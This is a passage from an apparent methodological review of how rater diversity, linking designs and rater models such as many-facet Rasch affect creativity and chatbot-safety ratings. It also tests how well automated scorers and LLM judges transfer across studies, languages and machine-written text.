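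Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, avoided this by hiring people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and collecting two-thirds of their data in languages other than English. For their dataset, Community Alignment, 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons between chatbot responses. The team also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between responses that leaned towards traditional or secular values, or towards economic security or self-expression. Substantial numbers of people in every country preferred each side, so a quota that adds only a handful of Brazilians to a pool can't represent the range of opinion in Brazil.

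Small panels of local raters can lack the diversity a task needs. *Pluralis v0.1*, by Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), is a dataset for testing whether chatbots respond safely and appropriately in six Asian countries and territories. Three local people rated each response. All eight of the Tamil- and Hindi-speaking raters in India were Hindu, although they had to judge religious offence, among other things. The Singapore panel had Malay and Tamil speakers but no one from the country's Chinese majority. Nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean-language responses. Parrish and colleagues warn that ratings from such groups carry the groups' biases and may not reflect a regional consensus.

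Quality checks can change the balance of a rater pool. The DICES team recruited 123 Americans to rate the 350 conversations and removed 19 for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The counts before and after show that the team removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. The removals may have been justified, but a builder who had promised a balanced pool would need to recruit replacements.

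### How many raters per group

The reliability formula for averaged ratings, rearranged, gives the number of raters needed:

*n* = *R* × (1 − *r*) / (*r* × (1 − *R*))

Here *R* is the reliability the builder wants and *r* is the average correlation between two raters. A reliability of 0.80 requires ten raters when *r* is 0.30, and 19 when *r* is 0.18, the agreement among the seven German students who judged collages. A builder who wants to know each group's standard needs that many raters in every group. Splitting ten raters evenly between two groups would give each group's average a reliability of only 0.68 when *r* is 0.30.

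Claims about how strict a group is require even more raters. Suppose raters from one population vary in severity with a standard deviation of half a point. Two panels of five from that population would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance, and two panels of 50 by about 0.1. Having each panel rate thousands more responses wouldn't reduce this difference, because it comes from which raters were chosen.

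Aroyo's team collected far more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) show why with one of these conversations. A user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user came back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Even with 48 raters, the 95% confidence interval for this 34-point gap runs from about 7 to 61 points. With three raters from each group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

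The number of raters in each group falls quickly when a builder wants to balance combinations of characteristics. The DICES team planned for 120 Americans in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, or ten people in each. Homan's team found that ethnicity alone made little clear difference to the ratings, but South Asian women were more likely than white raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. A pool balanced separately on ethnicity and gender could contain very few people from either group. These estimates are tentative because they come from 252 raters in total, but they are a reason to recruit more people from these groups.

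Kirk's team found that even 100 people were too few for choosing between models. The rankings changed so much from one random draw of 100 to the next that the top ten models were hard to tell apart. Aroyo and colleagues leave the ideal number of raters to future work. A builder can estimate this number in a pilot by having a large panel rate a few dozen responses, then drawing smaller groups from the panel at random and checking how much the scores change.

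### Responses that every group must rate

Take again the invented case in which Polish raters gave Polish stories an average of 3.2 and Arabic-speaking raters gave Arabic stories 2.8. In the simplest model, each rating is the quality of the story minus the severity of the rater:

rating = quality − severity

The Arabic stories could be 0.4 points worse, the Arabic-speaking raters could be 0.4 points stricter, or the stories could be 0.3 points better and the raters 0.7 points stricter. Adding the same number to the quality of every Arabic story and to the severity of every Arabic-speaking rater leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged. More ratings of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because they would fit them all equally well. Statistical software may still produce an answer, but only by assuming, for example, that the two panels are equally strict on average.

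The remedy is to have both panels rate some of the same stories. If the Polish raters give these common stories 3.0 on average and the Arabic-speaking raters give them 2.7, the second panel is 0.3 points stricter. The remaining 0.1 points of the original gap are a difference between the stories. The builder needs enough common stories to estimate the difference in strictness precisely. If the gap between the panels varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 20 common stories give a standard error of 0.11, which is larger than the remaining difference. With 100 common stories, the standard error falls to 0.05.

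Common responses should come from both groups of writers and cover the full range of quality. If they were all Polish, they would show only how strictly the Arabic-speaking panel treats Polish stories, which may not be how it treats Arabic ones. Language is a harder problem, because translating the common stories may remove the style that raters in one country admired. Bilingual raters can score both sets in the original, but they may judge differently from people who speak one language and may be stricter in one language than in the other. Short answers, such as uses for a fork, lose less in translation, so they link the panels better than stories do.

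The common responses also have to differ in ways that might divide the groups. If every story in the sample were equally novel and fitting, groups 1 and 2 from the opening example would give identical scores, and a researcher might conclude that they shared a standard. Zhang's team found this problem in data for training chatbots. Developers usually have a language model write several responses to a prompt and ask people to pick the best. When the researchers generated sets of four this way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response that leaned towards traditional values. In the other sets, raters who would have preferred such a response could not show it. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

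Raters in a large pool can each score a subset of the responses, which saves time and money. *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, by Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty, is a guide to these designs. The subsets must overlap so that a chain of shared responses connects every rater to every other. For example, one rater might share 30 responses with a second rater, who shares another 30 with a third. If no chain connects the Polish and Arabic-speaking raters, they form two separate pools.

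DICES contains both good and bad examples of linking. In its set of 350 conversations, every rater rated every conversation, so no rater's average depends on which ones they saw. An earlier set of 990 conversations went to raters in India and the United States, each of whom saw only part of it. In the second phase of that work, every conversation had equal numbers of raters from the two countries. Comparisons between the two sets are much less secure. Homan and colleagues estimate that the chance of a South Asian rater calling a conversation safe fell from 63% in the first phase to 11% in the third, which used the 350. But the researchers had chosen these new conversations to be more clearly provocative, and the third-phase raters all lived in the United States, while the earlier raters included people in India. The drop could come from the conversations, the raters or both.

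For Pluralis, teams in each country wrote prompts about local laws and taboos, each combining a short question with a picture. Fewer than 1% of these combinations appear in more than one country's set. One exception, about taking a pregnant wife to a graveyard, is in both the Pakistani and the Bangladeshi sets. Local prompts make the dataset useful for finding local failures, but they also mean that a higher failure rate in Korea than in India could reflect harder prompts or stricter raters. Even within Korea, raters agreed much more closely about English responses than about Korean ones, but different people had rated the two sets. Adding a few dozen shared prompts to each country's set would make such comparisons possible without losing the local material.

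### Separating quality from severity

Once the ratings are linked, a rater model can estimate the quality of every response and the severity of every rater together. Suppose one rater gives the ant bridge a 4 and painting with a fork a 3. Another gives the painting a 2 and a new idea, using the fork as a comb, a 3. Averaging puts the ant bridge at 4, the comb at 3 and the painting at 2.5. But the painting is the only idea both raters saw, and the second rater scored it one point lower. On the first rater's scale, the comb would therefore score 4, the same as the ant bridge.

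The many-facet Rasch model does the same thing with probabilities, which suits ratings better because they are whole numbers and some steps on the scale are harder to earn than others:

ln(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = *q* − *s* − *t*

Here *q* is the quality of the response, *s* is the severity of the rater, and *t* is the difficulty of the step from score *k* − 1 to score *k*. Suppose *q* is 1 and *t* is 0 for the step from 3 to 4. If a rater gives the response either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 82% for a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 and 62% for a strict rater with a severity of 0.5. The software searches for the values that make the actual ratings most probable, usually after fixing the average severity at zero.

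This correction matters most when raters see different subsets of the responses, as with the German pupils' answers. When every rater scores every response, it doesn't change their ranking.

Myszkowski and Storme (2019), in *Judge response theory?*, propose a wider family of models that treat differences between judges as part of how people judge, where older methods treat them as random error. One member of the family, the graded response model, gives each rater their own thresholds and their own sensitivity to quality:

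P(score *k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*q* − *b*)))

The threshold *b* is the quality at which this rater has a 50% chance of giving at least a *k*. The sensitivity *a* is how sharply the rater's scores follow quality. For a rater with *a* = 2, a response one unit above the threshold has an 88% chance of scoring at least *k*, and a response one unit below has a 12% chance. With *a* = 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so this rater's scores are much less informative about which response is better. Researchers can use these estimates to choose raters who complement one another, for example one who distinguishes well between weak ideas and another who distinguishes well between strong ones.

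However, the model estimates quality only from the ranking that most raters share. It therefore assigns a low sensitivity to any rater whose scores don't follow that ranking, whether the rater is careless or is carefully applying a different standard. In the nine-to-one pool, the one rater from group 2 would rank stories like A and B in the opposite order from everyone else, so the model would treat that rater as worse than uninformative.

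Correcting for severity doesn't solve this either. Group 1 gives stories A and B an average of 3.9, and group 2 gives them 3.7, so a rater model would estimate that group 2 is slightly strict and add 0.2 to its scores. Group 2's ratings would become 3.4 for A and 4.4 for B, exactly the reverse of group 1's. With equal numbers of raters from each group, both stories would get an estimated quality of 3.9. The model would remove the small difference in how the groups use the scale, but the large difference in what they value would count as error.

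To capture that difference, the model needs another term:

rating = quality − severity + group's adjustment for this response + error

Homan's team describes a model of this kind, in which the effect of a rater's ethnicity can vary from one conversation to the next. The models they report are simpler and let the effect vary with how harmful experts judged the conversation to be. The extra term needs several raters from each group for every common response, since one person's rating can't show whether the group shares their opinion. If the adjustments are close to zero, a single score will serve both groups, but if they are large, the builder has to reconsider whose standard the score should express.

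### MuCE, a large creativity dataset

MuCE is an important test of these choices because it is one of the largest collections of creativity ratings. In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) assembled it by asking creativity researchers around the world for their data and searching a public archive. They began with 321,572 rated responses to tasks such as alternate uses, stories, metaphors and scientific hypotheses, and had 245,030 in 11 languages after cleaning. Over a third are alternate uses, and each response originally had between 2 and 75 raters.

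The researchers fitted a graded response model to each source dataset, then used a genetic algorithm to search for the best set of raters. The algorithm tries many combinations, keeps those with the most reliable ratings, mixes and randomly changes them, and repeats. It dropped raters who added little information, but had to keep at least two per dataset. This is a sensible way to remove people who misunderstood the instructions. But because reliability rises when the remaining raters agree, it could also remove a minority with a consistent taste of its own. The researchers don't compare the raters they dropped with those they kept by country or background.

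The researchers then converted the model's estimates to whole numbers separately for each source dataset, so that the worst response in each scores 10 and the best scores 50. If one dataset came from professional designers and another from schoolchildren, the best response from each group would get 50. That would be hard to avoid without responses common to the datasets, but it means MuCE scores can't show which population is more creative or which raters were stricter.

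For training, the team used only English responses and applied a stricter filter, keeping a response only if all its raters agreed on its score. They discarded responses that scored below 20, then paired the remaining responses to the same prompt if their scores were at least 5 points apart. This left 42,058 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The team reasonably wanted to avoid training on noise, and agreement makes it less likely that a pair's order is an accident.

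In the opening example, such a filter would remove both Story A and Story B. Two groups that weight novelty and fit differently give a response the same score only if its novelty and fit are equal, as when a story with 4 for both gets a 4 from everyone. The filter would therefore also remove every other response that is original but impractical, or apt but ordinary. A model trained on the remaining pairs would learn that good stories beat bad ones, which both groups already believe, but not how to trade novelty against fit. Real ratings are whole numbers, so some responses with unequal novelty and fit would survive, but the filter would still remove the ones the groups disagree about most.

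The filter is also most likely to discard the responses with the most raters, which provide the best evidence about disagreement. If each rater has a 70% chance of giving a response its most common score, two raters will both give that score about half the time, but ten raters will all give it only 3% of the time. Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that requiring full agreement "may also mask genuine sources of rater disagreement that should be modeled". They add that their raters probably don't reflect the full range of human preferences.

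The method that gives the paper its title uses these pairs to train a language model to write more creatively. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, the training program reduces this quantity:

loss = −*w* × log(1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (*c* − *d*))))

Here *c* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the model has become to write the preferred response than it was at the start, and *d* measures the same for the rejected response. The constant *β* scales the difference between them. The formula is the one that reward models use for choices between pairs, with these changes in likelihood in place of scores and a new weight, *w*. Human raters choose the preferred response, and *w* sets how much that choice counts by adding up automated measures of the response's diversity, novelty, surprise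 and quality.

After training on these pairs, versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored higher than GPT-4o on novelty, diversity and surprise, but the same measures had been used to weight the training. A test with people is more convincing. In 320 comparisons, 15 people in the United States chose the more creative of two endings to a sentence. They preferred the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise to GPT-4o and three other models, though they saw only each model's best responses according to the automated measures. Because all the raters were in one country, the test can't show whether readers elsewhere would have made the same choices.

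It would be better to clean such a dataset by checking whether raters are consistent with themselves before checking whether they agree with each other. Showing each rater some responses twice would help, because careless raters contradict themselves more often than careful raters with unusual taste. Rating speed and repeated identical answers are also useful signs of carelessness that don't depend on agreement, and the DICES team used both. Homan and colleagues also looked at raters who disagreed unusually often, but they inspected each suspicious case by hand before removing anyone.

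### What the diverse datasets have changed

PRISM, DICES, Community Alignment and Pluralis all record who gave each rating, so later users can combine the groups' ratings in their own way. None is about creativity, but they are the best evidence on how a more varied rater pool affects an automated system.

| Dataset | Who rated | Did groups rate the same responses? | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
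| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | Rarely, because participants wrote their own prompts | Rankings of 21 models by region |
| DICES | 173 people in India and the US, and another 123 in the US | Yes, within each of its two sets | Safety ratings, especially by combinations of ethnicity, gender and age |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | At least ten people rated the same responses for 2,582 prompts | Values varied widely within every country in the related survey |
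| Pluralis | Three local people per response in six places | Almost never | Agreement between raters, from moderate to nearly perfect |

In PRISM, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These differences may partly reflect what people asked about, which varied by region, and small samples, which can easily shift the rankings of similar models. The researchers limited the effect of topic by balancing the types of conversation. They also found that people disagreed about the responses even when they had happened to use the same prompt, such as whether God exists.

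Only Zhang's team came close to testing whether training on diverse ratings changes a model. They trained Llama models on PRISM's prompts and original responses to favour one set of values at a time, such as traditional ones. The models barely changed. When the team replaced the responses with deliberately varied ones, the retrained models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. In both cases GPT-4o chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so that only the responses would differ between the two conditions. The experiment is good evidence that varied responses matter, but it used none of the choices made by PRISM's participants or by the 3,603 people behind Community Alignment, so it can't show what their diversity adds.

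Parrish's team used their local ratings to improve an LLM judge. A program repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions and examples in response to the judge's disagreements with the raters. This produced relative gains in accuracy of 4.7% for safety and 18.9% for cultural appropriateness. The larger gain for appropriateness would make sense if local raters know about etiquette and taboos that a general model doesn't take into account by default. However, the underlying models stayed the same, and the judge still missed roughly two-thirds of the violations people had found in the better-behaved chatbots. Aroyo's team didn't train a model on DICES.

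A direct test would keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the raters. Researchers could train one copy of a model on Indian raters' choices, another on American raters' choices and a third on an even mixture, then have new people from both countries judge all three. For creativity, the responses would need to include many like stories A and B, since those are where the copies could learn to differ.

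## Testing a trained scoring model on a new population

Developers usually report a scoring model's accuracy on held-out responses that answer the same questions as the training responses, were scored by the same raters, and often come from the same people. This is the easiest test for the model. A psychologist who wants to use the model with pupils in another country changes the questions, the people and the raters all at once.

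Harder tests change the questions, the study, the language or the raters. Scorers that correlate with human ratings at about 0.8 in the easiest test correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.8 in the harder ones, and the drop is difficult to predict without running the test.

### New responses to known questions

OCSAI, the scorer for alternate uses, reached a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings on responses from its own dataset that were held back from training. Its website, Open Creativity Scoring, describes this as close to the limit set by agreement among human raters. Luchini and colleagues report that a version trained on 6,000 responses exceeded 0.75. The underlying model reached 0.70 when shown 20 rated examples without further training.

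Scorers for other tasks do about as well. An earlier scorer from Luchini's group, for creative problem solving, was trained on only 2,000 responses and reached 0.79 to 0.80 for originality and 0.83 for quality (how effective the solution is). For *Automatic Scoring of Metaphor Creativity with Large Language Models*, DiStefano, Patterson and Beaty (2024) collected 4,589 metaphors from 1,546 people, and their models reached 0.70 to 0.72.

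A random split of the data can make a scorer look better than it is. Suppose thirty people suggest using a brick as a doorstop. Some of their answers will land in the training set and others in the test set, where the model can score them from memory. If each person gave several answers, the model may also have been trained on the same writer's style. Developers can avoid both problems by keeping all of a person's responses, and all copies of an idea, on the same side of the split. The model is also being tested against the same raters whose habits it learned in training, and developers can avoid this only by recruiting new raters.

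### New questions

The next test uses a prompt that was not in the training data. In their main English dataset, Luchini and colleagues held back every story written in response to the words "year", "week" and "embark". The correlation between the model's scores and the raters' scores was 0.80 on these stories, almost the same as the 0.81 on new stories written in response to prompts that were in the training data.

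The problem-solving scorer did much worse. Laverghetta and colleagues, four of whom also worked on that scorer, report a correlation of 0.41 between its scores and human ratings for questions outside its training data. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in human ratings that a straight line can predict from the scorer's scores. That share fell from about 64% to about 17%.

The tasks may explain why one scorer still worked and the other didn't, though nobody has tested this directly. A writer given three prompt words can tell almost any story, and much of what raters reward, such as detail, is similar from one prompt to the next. Word count correlated at 0.63 with the ratings of the "embark" stories. In problem solving, whether an idea is original depends on the dilemma. Suggesting a talk with the manager is an obvious answer to trouble at work, but it might be a surprising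 one to a quarrel between neighbours. A model can learn which answers are common for the questions in its training data without being able to predict which will be common for a new question.

The story test was also easier because each of the 153 participants wrote to seven prompts, so the people who wrote the "embark" stories had other stories in the training data. The same four raters scored all the stories, and only one prompt was new. Anyone with responses to several prompts can get a better estimate by leaving out each prompt in turn, training on the others, and reporting the worst result as well as the average.

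### New studies

A new study usually brings new participants, new instructions and new raters, even when the question is the same. Saretzki and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, ran the largest test of trained scorers under these conditions. They gathered 49,391 German responses from 2,320 people in eight studies by five research groups, covering 15 objects. Each group had trained its own raters, and the groups defined creativity slightly differently. Saretzki and colleagues left out two other datasets because these were in the scorers' German training data.

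The researchers compared OCSAI and CLAUS with GPT-4, which had no special training and received only a short definition of creativity in its prompt. The table's last column gives the range in which they expect a future study's correlation to fall.

| Scorer | Correlation, original German | Translated into English | Lowest and highest study, German | Expected in a new study, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
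| OCSAI | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.79 | 0.48 to 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 | 0.32 to 0.79 |
| CLAUS | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.51 | 0.36 to 0.55 |

CLAUS came last even though it was trained on five times as many responses as OCSAI, including some in German. Training a model on a language therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy in that language. Saretzki and colleagues think OCSAI did better because it combines special training with a more powerful underlying model, GPT-4o mini.

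The average for OCSAI hides a large difference between Studies 6 and 7. Participants in both studies answered questions about bricks, pens and car tyres.

| Object | OCSAI in study 6 | OCSAI in study 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Brick | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Pen | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Car tyres | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The correlation is 0.26 lower in study 7 for every object. The language and the objects were the same, so the difference must come from the participants, the instructions or the raters.

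Unreliable human ratings can also lower a correlation, because no scorer can predict random error. If the reference scores have a reliability of *R*, the highest expected correlation for a perfect scorer is the square root of *R*. The lowest reliability in any of the eight studies was 0.786, which gives a limit of 0.89. Rater error could therefore account for only a small part of the drop to 0.52 in study 7. CLAUS had its best German result in that study, so the responses were not impossible to score.

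Study 6 may instead have been unusually easy. Saretzki and colleagues point out that studies asking people for as many ideas as possible collect many plainly uncreative ones, which raters and models readily agree about. A high correlation can then come mostly from separating those ideas from the rest. A builder who cares about the best ideas should also calculate the correlation among responses that raters scored above average, though it will be lower for any scorer because those scores vary less.

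These scorers do better when compared with individual raters. In the five studies with at least three raters, Saretzki and colleagues calculated how closely each rater's scores followed the panel's total. The human raters averaged 0.74, OCSAI 0.80, GPT-4 0.74 and CLAUS 0.66, all on the original German. OCSAI ranked lowest on the panel in one study and highest in two. On this evidence, OCSAI could reasonably replace one trained rater on a German panel, a more modest use than replacing the whole panel.

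### New languages

Luchini and colleagues' study of stories in eleven languages is often the first evidence people cite for scoring across languages. They trained a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, on their English stories and 1,638 stories written to the "pen, paper, write" prompt, with 140 to 152 in each language. Correlations between the model's scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.72 for Chinese to 0.87 for English and Polish.

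The researchers divided each language's stories into five parts, trained the model on four parts from all eleven languages, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been the test set. Because every language was in the training data, the study doesn't test transfer to an unseen population. When the model scored an Arabic story, it had already learned from more than a hundred other Arabic stories, all on the same prompt and scored by the same Arabic-speaking raters. The result shows that one model can learn eleven panels' standards from fairly few examples, which is useful to a team that can collect ratings in each language it wants to score.

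Researchers could run the harder test on the same data by training the model on ten languages, testing it on the eleventh, and repeating this for each language. Even then, the test language would be new to the model only at the scoring stage, because XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained on text in 100 languages, including all eleven. Languages with little text online would probably be even harder to score accurately.

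The test may also have been easier in some languages than in others. The Polish stories resembled one another more than the stories in any other language did, so the Polish test stories were probably similar to ones the model was trained on.

In the closest thing to a test on a new language, Zielińska and colleagues (2023) used an early version of OCSAI, trained only on English responses, to score Polish responses to the alternate uses task. Saretzki and colleagues report that its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.42 to 0.72, depending on the object. Luchini and colleagues cite higher figures from the same work, 0.56 to 0.95, but these are latent correlations, which estimate how closely two measures would agree if neither contained random error. Latent correlations help show whether OCSAI's scores and the Polish ratings reflect the same concept of originality, but the lower figures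 are a better guide to how far to trust the score of a single response.

Translating responses into English before scoring them allows the use of English scorers, which have the most training data. Luchini and colleagues tested this with Google Translate and RoBERTa, the English counterpart of their multilingual model. The correlation changed by no more than 0.04 for nine of the eleven languages. It changed more for the other two, rising for one and falling for the other.

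| Language of the stories | Multilingual model, original text | English model, translated text |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The comparison changes the model as well as the text, so translation may not be the whole cause. The multilingual model may handle Chinese badly, in which case translation improves the scores by avoiding that weakness. Translation may also lose more of what the Arabic-speaking raters admired. A researcher could separate the effects of the model and the translation by also giving the translated stories to the multilingual model.

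In the German study, the same models scored the original and translated responses. Translation had a small effect on average, making OCSAI slightly worse and hardly changing the others, but its effect on particular objects could be large. CLAUS improved from 0.52 to 0.81 on bricks in study 6 and fell from 0.43 to 0.21 on socks in study 4. For car tyres, translation helped CLAUS in study 6 and hurt it in study 7. Poor translation is unlikely to be the main reason for these differences. A student of psychology and English checked 1,000 of the DeepL translations and judged only 2.4% inappropriate.

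No general rule about translation fits these results. Zielińska and colleagues found no substantial benefit for Polish either. A builder considering translation should score a sample with and without it and compare both sets of scores with local ratings, separately for each question.

### New raters

All of these tests on new studies changed both the writers and the raters. If a scorer does badly, the writers may have had ideas unlike those in its training data, or the raters may have used a different standard. Anyone building a scorer needs to know which, because new training responses would help with the first problem, but only new ratings would help with the second.

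Having two panels rate two sets of responses separates these causes. In this invented example, each figure is the correlation between the scorer and one panel's average ratings:

| | Raters from the original country | Raters from the new country |
|---|---|---|
| Responses from the original country | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Responses from the new country | 0.76 | 0.58 |

The correlation falls by 0.04 when the writers change and by another 0.18 when the raters change too. A conventional test would compare only the 0.80 with the 0.58, so it couldn't show that most of the drop came from changing the raters. The comparison is fair only if the two panels are equally reliable, because a smaller or less careful panel would lower the correlation on its own. The responses that both panels rate to check their severity can also be used for this test.

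None of the studies of automated creativity scorers described here used this design. The data behind multilingual scorers make the problem worse, because each language usually has its own raters. Patterson, Merseal and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 107,000 alternate uses in 12 languages for *Multilingual Semantic Distance*. The responses came from 22 laboratories, each of which supplied its own human ratings. Saretzki and colleagues trace the German training data of the specialised scorers to this collection. If the Polish laboratories' raters were strict, a scorer may learn to give lower scores to anything in Polish. This would distort any comparison between languages, but a correlation calculated within Polish wouldn't reveal it.

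The sample also has to be large enough. If a test on 150 responses finds a correlation of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.85, which is too wide to distinguish a modest loss from none. With 500 responses, the interval is about 0.77 to 0.83. These figures assume that each response comes from a different person, and 500 ideas from 30 people would be much less informative.

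Researchers already use these scorers on new samples without local human ratings. In *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge*, Haim, Haim and colleagues (2026) gave creativity tasks to 518 people, nearly all of them university students, in Austria, the United States, Singapore and Italy. They scored the alternate uses responses with only OCSAI and CLAUS, averaged the two scores, and used the average to split each country's sample into a more creative and a less creative half.

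Dividing each country's students at that country's own median was sensible, because a score of 0.6 may not mean the same in Singapore as in Italy. But this method still relies on the scorers ranking students correctly within each country, which the researchers couldn't check without human ratings. Haim and colleagues argue that using two scorers makes the results less dependent on the quirks of either. Averaging does reduce errors that differ between the scorers, but it keeps any error they share. It also gives more weight to the scorer whose scores vary more. In the Italian fork and shoe experiment by Domanti and colleagues, OCSAI's scores varied about twice as much as those of CLAUS, so a plain average would mostly have followed OCSAI. Dividing each scorer's results by their standard deviation before averaging would give the two equal weight.

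Researchers could have checked the scorer directly in each country with ratings for a few hundred local responses. Such a check applies only to the version tested. Saretzki and colleagues found that scores could change over time and with the number of responses submitted at once, and they warn that companies can change commercial models without notice. The Polish and German results also come from different versions of OCSAI, the first using GPT-3 and the second GPT-4o mini.

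### What a correlation leaves out

A scoring model can pass all these tests and still make the wrong decisions. Suppose local raters give three stories 2, 3 and 4, and the model gives them 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is 1, but with a pass mark of 3, two stories would pass on the raters' scores and only one on the model's.

Two sets of scores can have the same average and a perfect correlation and still lead to different decisions. If the raters give three stories 1, 3 and 5 and the model gives them 2.5, 3 and 3.5, one story reaches a pass mark of 4 on the raters' scores and none does on the model's. Model scores commonly have a narrower range like this because, when a prediction is uncertain, choosing a score near the middle can keep the error small. Luchini and colleagues found that their models were least accurate for the most and least original stories, which matters to anyone looking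 for exceptional work.

Whether a German response passes can depend on technical details of how OCSAI scores it. OCSAI gave 37.8% of the original responses a score of exactly 2.3. When the researchers translated the responses into English, 94.2% of its scores were exactly 1, 2 or 3. A pass mark of 2.5 would fail all the responses that scored 2.3, but some of them could pass after translation if OCSAI rounded them up to 3. OCSAI also gave consistently lower scores to ideas for bricks and knives, so a student given the brick question would be at a disadvantage.

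A test report should therefore include the average difference between the model and the local raters, the spread of each set of scores, and the number of responses on which they disagree about passing. Luchini and colleagues publish one useful figure of this kind, the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error used in training. For the multilingual model it was 0.50 points for English stories and 0.71 for Chinese ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. It combines two kinds of error:

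(root mean squared error)² = (average difference)² + variance of the differences

In the example with 2, 3 and 4, the model scores every story 1 point too low, so the average difference is 1 point and a builder could remove the whole error by adding a point. If the average difference were zero and the error just as large, the model would be scoring some stories too high and others too low, and adding a constant wouldn't fix that. When the people being scored belong to different groups, the builder needs the average difference and the size of the error for each group as well as overall.

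### Responses written by language models

Researchers increasingly use these scorers on text from language models, although the scorers were trained on text written by people. This is another change of population, and the scorers can fail in the same ways as they do in a new country. In the Italian experiment, OCSAI's scores for people's responses correlated with those of the two human raters at 0.59. When Domanti and colleagues included the responses from ChatGPT-4o, which made up 3,548 of the 4,813, the correlation fell to 0.28. This was partly because the human scores barely varied, but the scorers also differed from the raters on who was more original.

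The human raters placed ChatGPT-4o between the less creative and the more creative half of the students. OCSAI, CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o acting as a judge all placed it above both halves. ChatGPT-4o tends to explain its ideas at length, so Domanti and colleagues suspected that the automated scorers were giving higher scores for elaboration, the amount of detail in an answer. They cut every response down to its core idea and scored it again. An answer describing how to turn a shoe into a miniature Zen garden with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake would become "Portable Zen Garden".

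The average scores before and after the cut are below. The figures for people are approximate because they are midpoints between the averages of the two halves.

| Scorer | ChatGPT-4o, full text | People, full text | ChatGPT-4o, core idea | People, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 1.99 | 2.04 | Not scored | Not scored |
| OCSAI | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.63 |
| CLAUS | 3.31 | 3.03 | 3.02 | 3.03 |
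| ChatGPT-4o | 3.49 | 2.72 | 2.06 | 2.41 |

Domanti and colleagues conclude that the preference for machine responses disappeared, since all three scorers now ranked the more creative students first, although OCSAI's margin was not quite statistically significant. The table supports this conclusion for CLAUS and ChatGPT-4o, but OCSAI's preference only shrank, from about 0.21 to 0.14 points. The comparison with the more creative students also favors the students, because each scorer's "more creative" half was the half that scorer had rated highest.

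This also helps resolve an apparent conflict between earlier studies. Domanti and colleagues cite an experiment by Arora and colleagues (2025), in which OCSAI still preferred ideas from three language models after the researchers had shortened the ideas to their core content. Arora and colleagues compared the models with people as a single group. OCSAI shows the same preference in the Italian data when the comparison is made that way.

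Cutting the text shows where a preference comes from, but not whether it is wrong. The detail may be what makes an idea original, because many people might think of a garden in a shoe, but few would think of the toothpick rake. The human raters saw only the full responses. If they also scored the core ideas, researchers could see whether detail affects human scores less than automated ones.

Laverghetta and colleagues used the problem-solving scorer to choose questions, but language models had written both the questions and the answers. These answers were, on average, much longer than people's, and the scorer tends to give longer solutions higher marks. The correlation of 0.41 came from human answers to human questions, so it is weak evidence of how well the scorer worked here. Having people rate a few hundred of the machine answers would have provided a more relevant figure.

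Longer texts raise similar doubts. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared 100 stories people had posted on Reddit with 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters and an LLM judge scored the stories from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human raters saw little difference in creativity, giving the people's stories an average of 3.16 and the models' stories 3.27. The LLM judge gave the people's stories an average of 4.90 and all the models' stories a 5.

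Tutone and colleagues describe the judge's scores as strongly biased towards machine writing. The evidence for this is weaker for creativity, where the judge's gap of 0.10 points is about the same as the human raters' gap of 0.11. The judge's gap was statistically significant because its scores hardly varied. The evidence is much stronger for novelty, where the judge favoured the models by 0.70 points and the human raters favoured them by only 0.15. However, the people and the models had written to different prompts, which could account for some of the difference.

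The judge's scores agreed poorly with human ratings even for stories written by people. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only 0.23 for creativity, and for surprise it was essentially zero (0.01). Agreement was highest for elaboration, at 0.31, which was also the quality most closely tied to the judge's own creativity scores. The judge gave all five models the same creativity score, so a developer could not have used it to learn which one wrote the most creative stories. The experiment used only one judge, and others might do better.

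## Testing language models used as judges across cultures

An LLM judge can favour one population's standards even though it has no rater pool that a developer could replace. This bias can come from its training text, the human preferences used in its later training, and the wording and language of its prompt.

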